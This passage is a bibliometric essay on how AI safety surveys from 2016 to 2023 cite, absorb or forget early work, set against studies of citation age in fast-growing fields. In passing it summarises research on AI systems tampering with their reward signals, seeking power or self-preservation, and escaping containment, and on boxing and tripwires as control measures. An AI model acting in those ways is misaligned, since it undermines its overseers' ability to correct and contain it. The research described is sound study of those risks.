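These authors probably left out their own earlier papers because they had newer ones to cite or because the old ones no longer fitted the argument. If authors drop their own work this readily, the absence of somebody else's work is poor evidence that they don't know it.

Other omissions remain unexplained. The 2021 paper cites *Concrete Problems* but not the 2018 review. It also cites two later papers that Everitt helped to write, so its authors knew some of his research. The reference list can't show whether they never came across the review or read it and found that a survey of AGI theory had little bearing on their subject.

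### Shared authors and copying

Two lists can also overlap for reasons unrelated to the lasting value of the works in them. The most obvious reason is that the same people wrote both, since authors tend to cite their own work and work they already know. Hendrycks is the first author of 12 entries in the 2021 list, almost 6 per cent of it, and many of those are likely to appear in his other surveys.

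Among the core lists, however, shared authorship seems to have had little effect on overlap. The 2016 and 2021 documents have two authors in common but the lowest overlap of any pair, while the 2016 and 2018 documents have the highest overlap and no authors in common. Three pairs are too few for a general rule, and the 2016 and 2021 documents are also the furthest apart in time. Still, differences in subject and date outweighed any effect of shared authorship.

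Personal contact may have mattered more. Amodei and colleagues thanked Laurent Orseau, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Taylor for comments or discussion, and these three wrote or co-wrote five of the 22 works that reappear in 2018. Orseau had also published with Everitt and Hutter by then. When two groups consult the same few experts, their lists will partly overlap even if neither group has searched the older literature.

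Copying is harder to detect. Authors sometimes take references from an earlier survey without reading the works, and mistakes repeated from one list to the next can reveal this. These lists contain no such repeated mistakes. Amodei and colleagues list "The Off-Switch" with no place of publication, while Everitt and colleagues give the full title, the conference and the page numbers. The 2018 list dates David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* to 1738 and the 2021 list to 1739. So the later authors did not simply paste in the earlier entries. They could still have used an earlier survey as a reading list and looked up the details themselves, which would leave no trace. That is one of the intended uses of a survey, provided that they read what they found.

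### Evidence of separate communities

Reference lists might also differ because researchers belong to groups that rarely meet. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how much people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics. They use "safety" for topics such as robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk, and "ethics" for topics such as fairness, accountability and the immediate social effects of algorithms.

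The study collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve machine learning, language processing and specialist conferences. It took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to check that each was relevant. That left 6,442 papers. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Only 9.5 per cent were mixed. The study then gave each author one of the same three labels, based on all their papers, and linked any two who had written together. It left out people with only one paper.

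In Roytburg and Miller's network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Randomly reshuffling the labels and links did not produce separation this strong. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a field to 90.7 per cent.

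The headline figure, that 83.1 per cent of links stay inside one field, makes safety and ethics look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51 per cent) were mixed, meaning they had written something that touches both fields. The published rates are 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, and these match the overall rate exactly if it counts only links among pure safety and pure ethics authors. The overall rate therefore seems to describe only these specialists, who make up the other half of the network. Random pairing among them would put about 50 per cent of links inside one field, so the divide between specialists is real, but most people who publish repeatedly are mixed.

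All three core documents are on the safety side of this divide, so it can't explain most of the differences between their reference lists, including why the 2018 and 2021 lists cite such different work on safety. It may help explain why neither later list includes any of the six fairness papers that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it can't show whether theorists on the Alignment Forum and experimenters at conferences form separate groups.

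### From writing together to citing

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because, they argue, it shows collaboration more directly, while citations are noisy, one-directional and imperfect signs that anyone has taken in an idea. A citation may be praise, criticism or a courtesy, but co-authors have worked on a paper together. Citations also take time to build up, so a fair comparison between an old paper and a new one has to adjust for age, and it is not obvious how to do that in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints.

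Those are good reasons if the question is who works with whom, but co-authorship is less direct evidence than citations of which earlier work is remembered. Somebody who has written with ethics researchers has probably heard of the main work in ethics but need not cite it, and somebody who hasn't can still read their papers. Amodei and colleagues cited five works from MIRI, while remarking that its research was more philosophical than their own and had not focused much on modern machine learning. The 2021 survey cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, none of whom worked on the survey.

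The choice of papers also matters. Roytburg and Miller include any conference paper that contains their keywords. Picking a couple of hundred papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon would avoid many irrelevant ones. But a canon consists of works that people still remember, so a network built from it would reveal little about the works they have forgotten. The network could also change a good deal with the addition of the many less famous papers from fellowship programmes and small non-profits.

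## Which early writings disappear from later lists

Finding forgotten works requires starting with the early literature and checking whether later lists cite it. The table below does this for ten works published between 1994 and 2012. They were hand-picked, not randomly sampled, and all are fairly well known among people who have read the early literature, so they have probably survived better than the typical early essay.

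### Ten works in four lists

| Work | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, "The First Law of Robotics" (1994) | yes | no | no | open |
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | no | no | no | open |
| Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | no | no | no | open |
| Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) | yes | yes | no | open |
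| Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Dewey, "Learning What to Value" (2011) | yes | no | no | open |
| Ring and Orseau, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) | no | yes | no | no |
| Yampolskiy, "Leakproofing the Singularity" (2012) | no | no | no | open |
| Goertzel and Pitt, "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012) | no | no | no | open |

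This is another original count by hand, from the same versions of the lists. A work is present if the list has an entry for any version of the work. Later papers by the same authors don't count, even when they develop the same idea. The first three columns cover the complete lists of 170, 210 and 210 entries. The 2023 column is a partial check of the version dated February 2024. In that column, "yes" means that Ji and colleagues cite the work in their main text. "No" means that the work would fall within the first 80 entries of their alphabetical list, the part that was checked, but is missing. "Open" means that neither check settled the question.

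The 2016 and 2018 lists each include four of the ten works, the 2021 list includes none, and the 2023 list includes at least two. Two of the four works in the 2016 list (50 per cent) are also in the 2018 list, compared with 13 per cent of the 2016 list as a whole. But with only four works, a single citation changes the first figure by 25 percentage points.

Four works are missing from all three complete lists. Two of them, *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, were files on MIRI's website. The other two, by Yampolskiy and by Goertzel and Pitt, were journal articles. All six works that appear at least once came out in a journal, an academic book or conference proceedings. Everitt and colleagues also cite a 2002 page on Yudkowsky's own website and two of his LessWrong posts, so informal publication may not explain why the two files, which he also wrote, are missing.

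Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2014 survey lists both of the missing MIRI files among its references, so at least two of the ten works appear there. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues refer readers to that survey for earlier work and also cite the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A reader who started from the review and looked up only those two documents would therefore find at least eight of the ten works.

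The 2021 list gives readers fewer ways to find the early writings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has no entry for the 2014 survey or the 2018 review, though it does cite the 2016 paper, which would lead a reader to four of the ten. The oldest document in its overview of related agendas is a set of research priorities from 2015, which it calls "an early work". It cites older works on other subjects, Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* and a 1956 article on the bad effects of measuring performance, but not the older writing about the dangers of advanced AI.

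### Four readings of an absence

A survey may omit an early work because later research has superseded it. In that case the survey should cite newer work on the same problem, and the evidence is stronger if the newer work proves or tests what the earlier one only argued. The early work may also have been absorbed, meaning that the survey's authors use its idea but credit somebody else or nobody. When an idea is so familiar that nobody gets the credit, sociologists call this obliteration by incorporation. If the survey leaves out the whole subject and its authors say they are writing about something else, the early work was probably out of scope.

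Forgetting is the last of the four explanations and the hardest to show. The best evidence would be a survey that takes up the early author's problem, treats it as new or credits it to someone else, and cites nothing that would lead a reader to the earlier work. Even then, the survey's authors might know the work and think little of it. The explanations also overlap. A survey author who learns an idea from a newer paper may never have heard of the older one, so the older paper can be missing both because the field has superseded it and because that author doesn't know it.

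### Ring and Orseau's paper survives three changes of name

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 paper is the only one of the ten known to be in three of the four lists. It concerns agents that can alter their own observations. For a reinforcement learner that can do this, and which learns by trying to maximize its reward, it might be easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do the work the reward is for.

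The problem has gone by several names. Amodei and colleagues treated it in 2016 as part of "reward hacking", which they called a generalisation of the older term "wireheading". Everitt and colleagues discussed it in 2018 as "reward corruption" and cited Ring and Orseau (2011) for the claim that such systems may feed themselves maximal reward. Ji and colleagues call it "reward tampering", a special case of reward hacking, and cite the same paper. Gavin complained about this kind of renaming in the 2023 shallow review, but in this case a researcher who knows only the newest term can still find the 2011 paper directly through Ji and colleagues' citation.

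The idea also changed in substance as later research built on the 2011 paper. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues reported that agents are much less prone to the problem if they plan with a model of the world and the designer has written their reward function in advance. They added that the problem returns in another form when the agent learns its reward function, because the agent may then influence the data it learns from. Ji and colleagues, following a 2021 paper by Everitt and others, distinguish interference with the reward function from interference with the information that feeds it.

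Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper may have survived partly because Orseau had contacts with the people who wrote the 2016 and 2018 documents. Ji and colleagues cite the paper in the same paragraph where they rely on Everitt's later work. These connections don't make the citations undeserved, but most writings from 2011 had no such advantage.

The 2021 list is the exception in leaving out Ring and Orseau's paper. The survey discusses the gaming of objectives at some length, using the examples of a boat-racing program that scored highly by going the wrong way and hitting other boats, and a story about a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. Both examples involve exploiting a bad measure, not seizing the instrument that reports it. The survey then recasts the problem in terms of machine learning: a learned measure of value has errors, a second system that maximises it will look for those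 errors, and researchers should therefore make the measure robust against attack. On this account, Ring and Orseau's particular scenario was outside the discussion, and a newer framing had replaced the general one. Ji and colleagues cite the paper again two years later, so the field had not forgotten it.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky lose the citation but keep the idea

Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its current goal, improves itself and gathers resources. Everitt and colleagues listed these intermediate goals in 2018, citing Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

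Three years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* said that unintended goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking sometimes emerge in AI systems. It cited "The Off-Switch Game" for self-preservation and a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and others for power-seeking. It repeated Omohundro's claim but did not cite him.

There is a strong case that newer work superseded the older essay here. According to Ji and colleagues, Turner and his co-authors proved that, under some common assumptions, the best strategies in a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions tend to seek power. A machine learning researcher in 2021 had good reason to prefer a theorem to an informal argument. But the theorem does not replace everything in the older essay, which also covers goal preservation and self-improvement, and a reader who sees only the newer citations would not know that somebody had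 made the general argument 13 years earlier.

Ji and colleagues cite Omohundro and Bostrom for the argument, Turner for the proof, and then a study by Ethan Perez and others that asked language models questions designed to bring out power-seeking tendencies. Perez's group found significant levels of these tendencies and found that training on human feedback made them stronger. Anyone who had stopped comparing lists in 2021 would have recorded Omohundro's essay as lost, so a single absence, even from a major survey, doesn't show that a work has disappeared.

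Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* appears in none of the three complete lists. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on what they want now. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues included a section on morality where the idea would have fitted. They wrote that there is little consensus on which moral theory is right, and reviewed proposals to build AI on evolutionary psychology, Stoic virtues, game theory or lasting uncertainty between moral theories, but left out Yudkowsky's.

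*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* makes a proposal similar to Yudkowsky's. It suggests building systems that estimate which objectives people would endorse, by simulating deliberation about competing values. For this it cites the philosopher John Rawls, whose "reflective equilibrium" is the state a person reaches after adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. It would be unfair to call this forgetting, because Rawls's idea is older than Yudkowsky's and could have led to the 2021 proposal on its own. The reference list can't show whether Yudkowsky's proposal was rediscovered or absorbed. It was rediscovered if the 2021 proposal was developed from Rawls without drawing on Yudkowsky, and absorbed if a co-author had read Yudkowsky years before and no longer thought of the idea as his.

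Ji and colleagues write that "coherent extrapolated volition" was developed to formalise the role of reflection in shaping human moral values, and there they cite only a 2022 publication by Søvik. The exact name leaves no doubt about where the idea came from, but newcomers would think it dates from 2022 rather than 2004. They might still find the original through Søvik, but the passage leaves out the history in between, including any objections people raised. Ji and colleagues go straight on to algorithms, inspired by the concept, that imitate moral reflection. Some readers may therefore want to build on the concept, and the old objections would be most useful to them.

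### Confinement goes together with its literature

In "Thinking Inside the Box", Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered how the owners of an AI that only answers questions, which they called an oracle, might control it. Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity", from the same year, is also about confinement. The subject was still active in 2018. Everitt and colleagues' paragraph on it has seven citations, five of them to work from 2016 or 2017.

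They reported that almost any kind of AGI can be turned into an oracle by restricting its contact with the world. One of the newer proposals was to run the system in encrypted form, so that its answers are encrypted too and only someone with the key can choose to read them. They also described a tripwire. In one mathematical model of agents, death counts as a reward of zero, so a system whose rewards are always negative would prefer to end its own existence once it was clever enough to see how. Designers could use this to stop a superintelligence that arrived before they were ready.

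The 2018 list omits Yampolskiy's article but includes his later work. He wrote a 2016 paper on the containment problem with James Babcock and Janos Kramar, which is in the 2016 list, and a 2017 set of guidelines on containment with them, which is in the 2018 list. Other researchers cited his newer writing on the same subject, so the article's being superseded explains its absence well enough up to that point.

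The 2021 list includes none of the seven works, nor the 2016 containment paper. The 2023 list omits at least four of the seven. Confinement is neither one of the four problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* nor one of the four parts into which Ji and colleagues divide alignment.

Nothing in the later surveys suggests that a better method had replaced confinement. The closest thing to a reason for omitting the earlier work comes from Everitt and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that it may be infeasible to keep a highly intelligent AGI in its box, but that boxing might still be useful for more limited systems. All the systems that existed in 2021 and 2023 were more limited, so this judgement was a reason to keep reading the confinement literature.

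Scope better explains what the 2021 list leaves out. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for machine learning researchers about what their research could do, and confinement is largely a matter of the computers and people around a model. Yet the paper's fourth problem, systemic safety, does cover those surroundings. The paper recommends better computer security because intruders might take control of a system, and because some systems will be unsuitable for wide release and will need secure machines. This security is mainly meant to keep attackers out, whereas Armstrong and Yampolskiy wanted to keep the AI in. Many of the same measures would serve both purposes, so some of the older work may have been relevant.

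Scope is a weaker explanation for the omission in 2023, because Ji and colleagues list escape from containment among the things that dangerous AI systems might do. Perhaps isolation had become such ordinary practice that nobody thought it needed a citation, in which case the idea was absorbed. Or Ji and colleagues may not have known about the dozen years of writing on containment, though they cite some of Armstrong's other work. Of everything in the table, the containment work is the best candidate for a real loss. Readers of the survey would learn that escape is a danger, but would have to look elsewhere for what researchers had already proposed to prevent it and why some of them doubted those proposals could work.

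### The remaining works

Daniel Dewey argued in "Learning What to Value" that designers should build agents that learn what to value instead of agents that pursue a fixed reward. The 2018 list omits the paper, but the review has several paragraphs on learning a reward function from human actions, people's choices between video clips, and stories. By 2021 "value learning" was a subheading in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with no source given for the term. The paper seems to have been partly absorbed and partly superseded, since the later methods came with experiments. All three complete lists do include the 2015 research priorities, which Dewey co-wrote.

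Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk is in both the 2016 and the 2018 lists. Amodei and colleagues cited it as an example of concern about the long-term effects of AI, and Everitt and colleagues cited it for reasons to distrust AI modelled on the human brain. Both cited it alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a longer and more recent book that covers similar ground, and an author with room for one reference might well choose the book. The 2021 list includes neither, so the book did not replace the chapter there. The 2021 paper describes its focus as problems likely to become harder within the decade, so general arguments about superintelligence were probably outside its scope.

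A reference list can also include a book without naming a particular chapter in it. This chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Ji and colleagues cite a 2011 work by the same two people when they define global catastrophic risk. If that work is a later printing of the volume, they cite the book that contains the chapter, whether or not the chapter has its own entry.

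Of the three complete lists, only the one from 2016 includes the paper by Weld and Etzioni, which Amodei and colleagues cited as history. They did not connect it with their own problem of side effects, although a robot that must not harm anyone while carrying out a plan faces a very similar problem. They said that side effects and reward hacking had less earlier work behind them than their other problems did. By 2016 most AI researchers had moved from classical planning to learning systems, so the paper would have seemed out of date when the 2018 and 2021 documents were written. The subject has since come back, and Ji and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Klassen and others on avoiding side effects in symbolic planning systems, the tradition to which classical planning belongs. Their list also includes Asimov's laws of robotics themselves, dated 1942.

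*Creating Friendly AI* disappeared from the later lists, and its main term has mostly fallen out of use too. In 2001 Yudkowsky used "friendly" for an AI that is safe and benevolent by design, while later researchers mostly speak of "aligned" systems. In the 2018 list the phrase "Friendly AI" appears in one title, a 2015 piece on policy. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, "friendliness" is a virtue that chatbots might exhibit, next to honesty. A search for the old term in the later surveys would find almost nothing, and a title search for "alignment" would miss the book. The book's broad aim is now so common that no single source would get credit for it, which is consistent with absorption. The lists don't show whether anybody still uses its more specific proposals.

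Goertzel and Pitt connected safety with open-source development, as their title indicates. One would not expect their article in the 2016 or 2021 lists, which are mostly technical. The 2018 review, however, has a section on policy and reports a finding by Armstrong and others that sharing information between teams can make a race to build AGI more dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt's article would have been an obvious source for the opposing view. Everitt and colleagues may have thought it unimportant, or they may have left it to the 2014 survey, which they recommend for further reading on policy. By 2023 the question had become whether developers should release highly capable models openly at all, which Ji and colleagues raise with recent citations.

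### Announced changes of direction and silent ones

The surveys openly described the field's move from theory towards experiment. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues argued that the empirical study of practical problems would be useful across a wide range of risks, near and distant. Two years later Everitt and colleagues described how several research agendas had tried to bring the sometimes "lofty" problems of AGI down to concrete problems in machine learning. They thought that in one of these agendas, from Berkeley, the connection with AGI had "all but vanished". Everitt and colleagues weren't part of the turn to machine learning, and much of what they reviewed was mathematical theory, so their account is useful for showing how the change looked from the theory side.

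Ji and colleagues gave the fullest justification. They wrote that much of the discussion of alignment rests on classic works that predate large language models. Since scientific theories must be open to refutation, it is plausible that some of the old problems now matter less and others more. They concluded that researchers should look for new problems and approaches.

That view is reasonable but general. They don't say which of the classic problems have become less important, or what result showed it. Their citations also count against reading the passage as a dismissal. Both early works they are known to have kept gave later researchers something to prove or test. Omohundro's argument led to a theorem and to experiments on language models, and Ring and Orseau's led to a more exact account of when agents interfere with their rewards. With only two examples, this may be coincidence. If it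 reflects how the field chooses which early work to keep citing, an old essay's chances of being cited depend less on where it first appeared than on whether someone later turned its claim into a technical question.

None of the four documents formally declares a line of research closed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes itself as a revision of the 2016 list of problems, made with five years of hindsight and limited to those that remain unsolved. Strictly, that would imply that every problem it dropped had been solved, but nobody would say so of reward tampering or confinement. If a survey stated that a group had tried an approach and explained why the group stopped, that would rule out most of the competing explanations for an absence. Gavin came close to this in 2023 by calling one group's experiments "defunct". A survey can also mistakenly drop work that is still going. The researcher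 missing from the 2024 edition of that review could object and see his section restored, but someone who wrote a paper in 1994 or 2001 is much less likely to be reading the latest survey closely enough to do the same.

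## What large citation studies say about forgetting in fast-growing fields

Papers in natural language processing (NLP), computer vision and machine learning cite much more recent work than they did ten years ago. AI safety researchers who leave out the writings of 2001 or 2008 may therefore be doing what researchers in these related fields do. Anyone who calls AI safety unusually forgetful has to allow for this and for growth, because when a field publishes more every year, recent work makes up a large part of what its researchers could cite.

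### Citation age in AI and other fields

Citation age is the number of years between a paper's publication and that of a work it cites. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) measured it for 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research. The average was about six years, and about 62 per cent of the cited papers came from the five years before the citing paper. Works at least ten years old made up about 30 per cent of references in 2014 but only 17.5 per cent in 2021.

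Part of that fall comes from longer reference lists, which grew by 42 per cent over the same seven years. On these figures, the typical list grew from 20 references to 28 while the share of old works fell from 30 to 17.5 per cent, so the number of old works fell only from six to about five and the number of newer ones rose from 14 to about 23.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) tested whether the trend toward citing newer work was specific to NLP. They used the Semantic Scholar database to examine the references of about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022, in 15 fields. The mean age of cited papers fell from above 12 years to below 7 in four AI fields (NLP, computer vision, machine learning and arXiv's general AI category). It barely changed on average in four other computer science fields, and it rose in particle physics and differential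 equations.

The starting figure of 12 years depends heavily on arXiv's general AI category, where the mean was 17.6 years in 2013 and 12.2 a year later. That category received twice as many papers in 2013 as in 2014, so an unusual batch may have distorted that year's mean. In the other three fields, the mean still fell by more than a third, from about 10.5 years to 6.5.

For *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled 1 per cent of the papers in each of 20 fields, from a database of about 240 million, for the years 1980 to 2023. Many fields, including psychology and linguistics, had begun to cite old work less. The fall from the earlier peak was 12.8 per cent in NLP and 5.5 per cent in machine learning. Wahle and colleagues describe the 12.8 per cent in one place as a fall in mean citation age and in another as a fall in citations to works over ten years old. Either way,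 it is much smaller than the 44 per cent drop in mean age that Nguyen and Eger found for NLP, so the size of the change depends a good deal on which papers one counts.

### Forgetting or growth

Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as "the tendency to not cite enough relevant good work from the past". They say nobody can measure this directly because judging what is enough, relevant or good takes an expert. They measured the age of references instead, and see its sharp drop since 2014 as a reason for researchers to ask whether they put enough effort into reading older papers. Wahle and colleagues also warn that researchers who forget too much earlier work will reinvent concepts and methods their field already had.

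Nguyen and Eger think the drop in citation age is a natural result of rapid output. In their data, the drop was steepest in the fields where submissions grew fastest. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose about fivefold, from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022.

The studies combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is dilution, meaning that old papers make up a smaller share of what is available as new ones are added, which is a matter of arithmetic. The second is obsolescence, meaning that old results go out of date sooner, which needs evidence case by case. Their example of obsolescence is the automatic scoring of machine-written text, where methods from the early 2000s dominated for years until much better ones replaced them in the late 2010s.

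### Working out the growth correction

Suppose a field's annual output has grown by the same proportion *g* every year for a long time. Output *k* years ago was then 1/(1+*g*)^*k* of today's, and works published before the latest *k* years make up the same fraction of everything published so far. The average age of all the works is 1/*g* years, counting this year's as zero.

| Yearly growth in output | Share of all works that predate the latest three years | Average age of all works |
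|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 10 years |
| 20% | 58% | 5 years |
| 50% | 30% | 2 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 12.5% | 1 year |

If authors picked references at random, one in eight would predate the latest three years in a field that doubles every year, compared with three in four in a field growing at 10 per cent a year. If annual growth rose from 10 to 20 per cent and stayed there, the average age of random references would eventually halve, from ten years to five. The fivefold rise in NLP submissions is equivalent to growth of about 20 per cent a year, and the mean citation age in Nguyen and Eger's sample of NLP papers was 6.2 years for 2022. Growth could therefore account for most or all of the fall in citation age, but confirming this would require data on the field's output before 2013.

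Wahle and colleagues tried to correct for growth by dividing each field's mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. NLP's adjusted figure still fell by 10.4 per cent, so they concluded that growth doesn't explain the trend. But their correction works in the wrong direction. If a field's output doubled from 10,000 papers to 20,000 while its citation age stayed the same, the adjusted figure would drop by 7 per cent, and its authors would wrongly appear more forgetful. A sound correction would raise the figure when growth is faster, because faster growth lowers the expected citation age.

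A better measure would compare the share of old works in a reference list with their share of everything the authors could have cited. Equal shares would mean that the authors had not favoured new work. If old works made up 10 per cent of the available literature but only 5 per cent of the references, new work would have had some kind of advantage. Nguyen and Eger similarly call for a statistical model of expected citation age, with bias defined as the departure from it.

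Even a good correction for a field's growth doesn't fully settle whether the field is forgetting its older work. Under steady growth and random choice of references, each old paper would keep receiving the same number of citations every year, because the number of papers citing it would grow as fast as the number competing with it. The field would have forgotten nothing in that sense, but a newcomer who read a single reference list would see fewer old works on it each year, which could still be harmful even if growth explains it.

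### AI safety papers at machine learning conferences

AI safety has grown much faster than NLP. The machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2026, based on a language model's classification of all accepted papers by title and abstract. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, so the number slightly more than doubled each year on average. In 2026, ICLR and ICML accepted 999 before NeurIPS had taken place.

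Only 215 of the 2,328 papers (9 per cent) came out before 2024, and the average age of all 2,328 in 2026 is one year, as the formula predicts for a field that doubles annually. A survey that cited 100 of them at random would include about nine from before 2024 and probably none from 2019. Without the correction, that would look like a lack of interest in older work.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) cites 210 works, of which 98, or 47 per cent, date from 2018 or earlier. If the literature it drew on had been doubling every year, a random selection would have included only about 12 per cent from that period. The list therefore doesn't show a general preference for new work. But this is not a fair test of how the paper treated AI safety's own past, since many of the older entries come from economics, philosophy and general machine learning, where output grows more slowly.

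The correction for growth also has to be made topic by topic. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), while only 27 are about agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. Growth in interpretability explains why an early essay on agents takes up a smaller part of a general survey, but not why a survey would omit it from a section on its own subject, where there are few other papers to cite. The omission of the early writings on confining an AI, which are among the ten works traced earlier, is therefore harder to attribute to growth than the overall numbers suggest.

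Most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to such an organisation or to a funder of safety work. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did (16 per cent), although some links probably went undetected. Many of the newer authors presumably trained elsewhere and never read the early forum posts and essays. If so, growth may itself cause forgetting, and a correction that treats every gap as dilution would hide that.

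These figures understate the older literature because they leave out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, and because they begin in 2019, when AI safety researchers had already been writing for well over a decade. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is also unclear. Correcting the figures properly would require yearly counts for all these outlets, going back to about 2000.

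### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) avoids much of the growth problem by comparing papers from the same conferences and period. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, up to 2022, and identifies industry funding from the acknowledgements. Industry-funded papers cited more recent work, and less old work, than unfunded papers. Both groups had much the same literature to choose from, so growth alone can't explain the difference. Subject matter might explain some of it, because NLP and computer vision have the most industry-funded papers and, in Nguyen and Eger's data, the youngest references.

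A field can also overlook recent, well-known work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with research on evaluation metrics, which score them afterwards. The two do nearly the same job, but in samples of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, citations between the two fields made up less than 10 per cent of the total. Gehrmann blames this separation for duplicate terminology and repeated mistakes.

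He also gives a case where it affected a conclusion. Researchers who built a benchmark for reward models found that models struggled to judge difficult translations and called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tested any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tried one from 2022 that is far smaller than the language models on the benchmark. It beat the best of them at judging translations into Chinese but did worse on translations into English. Nguyen and Eger had used the scoring of text as their example of healthy progress, in which researchers replace old methods with better ones, but researchers in a neighboring field had not noticed the better methods.

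Writing with language models may push citation ages back up. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that the models cite older work than human authors do, even among works from before 2024, which could have been in every model's training data. The gap was widest for citations that contrast one work with another, at around three years for some models. If researchers let models choose their references, average citation age could rise without anyone reading more of the older literature, making it a poorer measure of what a field remembers.

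### What happens to papers after a review cites them

Surveys also change what later authors cite. McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied this in *Creative Destruction*, using 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016 in 1,155 journals. They defined reviews as articles from Annual Reviews, a publisher that invites experts to summarise their research areas. About 509,000 of the 5.9 million articles were cited in at least one of these reviews.

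Citations to most articles rise for a few years and then fade, so simply comparing an article's citations before and after a review cites it would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland built a statistical model that predicts how many citations an article will get each year from its age, length, journal and several other features. They checked whether an article's actual citations differed from the prediction after a review cited it. They didn't count citations from the reviews themselves.

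Articles cited in reviews may already have differed from other articles. To account for this, the model includes a measure of how "reviewable" each article was, based on how often other papers cited it alongside works that reviews had covered. High-scoring articles that no review cited show roughly what would have happened to the reviewed articles if no review had cited them.

An article's expected citations in every later year were about 11 per cent lower after one review had cited it, and about 30 per cent lower after three had. The effect varied widely with the kind of article. Among articles that reviews had cited, the median predicted loss was nearly 40 per cent per review, while around 30 per cent of articles gained citations. McMahan and McFarland conclude that later authors typically cite the review instead of the articles it discusses.

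To see which articles gain, they looked at how often other papers cited works from a review's reference list together in the seven years before and after the review. They matched about 6,500 reviews with similar articles that were not formal reviews. Before a review, the literature tended to form separate clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards, citations were more concentrated on a handful of works, often ones that had linked two clusters. The shift was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation on each of their two measures, but it remained after the matching.

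Later authors can therefore learn an idea from a survey and cite the survey, so the idea survives but the original paper drops out of their reference lists. In the overlap figures given earlier, the 2021 core list repeats only 4 per cent of the works that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016, but it also includes their paper. How many of the other works stay in use depends partly on how many readers look up that paper.

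An entry in a survey is weaker evidence that a work has survived than it seems, because most of the articles that McMahan and McFarland studied were cited less after a review cited them. The effect may differ in size in AI safety, where surveys are often preprints without the standing of an invited review, and where early sources include essays and forum posts that few journal authors would have cited anyway.

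### Why a few famous papers stay on the lists

Most papers fade, but the best-known ones in large fields hardly do. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and calculated the correlation between each ranking and the next year's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000.

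In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before. Citations to papers just outside the top 1 per cent fell by about 17 per cent a year, and citations to those below the top 5 per cent fell by close to a quarter. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with new work fall back on well-known papers, and that authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs.

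Famous old works can keep being cited even as the average age of citations falls. A paper can cite three of them alongside 40 works from the past two years. Older work that is only moderately well known then loses citations, and most early AI safety essays probably belong in that group.

It is less clear whether an AI safety survey will favour famous papers from AI safety or from machine learning. With about 1,000 conference papers in 2026, AI safety is at the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where rankings still change a lot from year to year. But many AI safety authors also work in machine learning, and the same three conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025. "Intriguing properties of neural networks", one of the four works in all three shorter core lists, is a machine learning classic.

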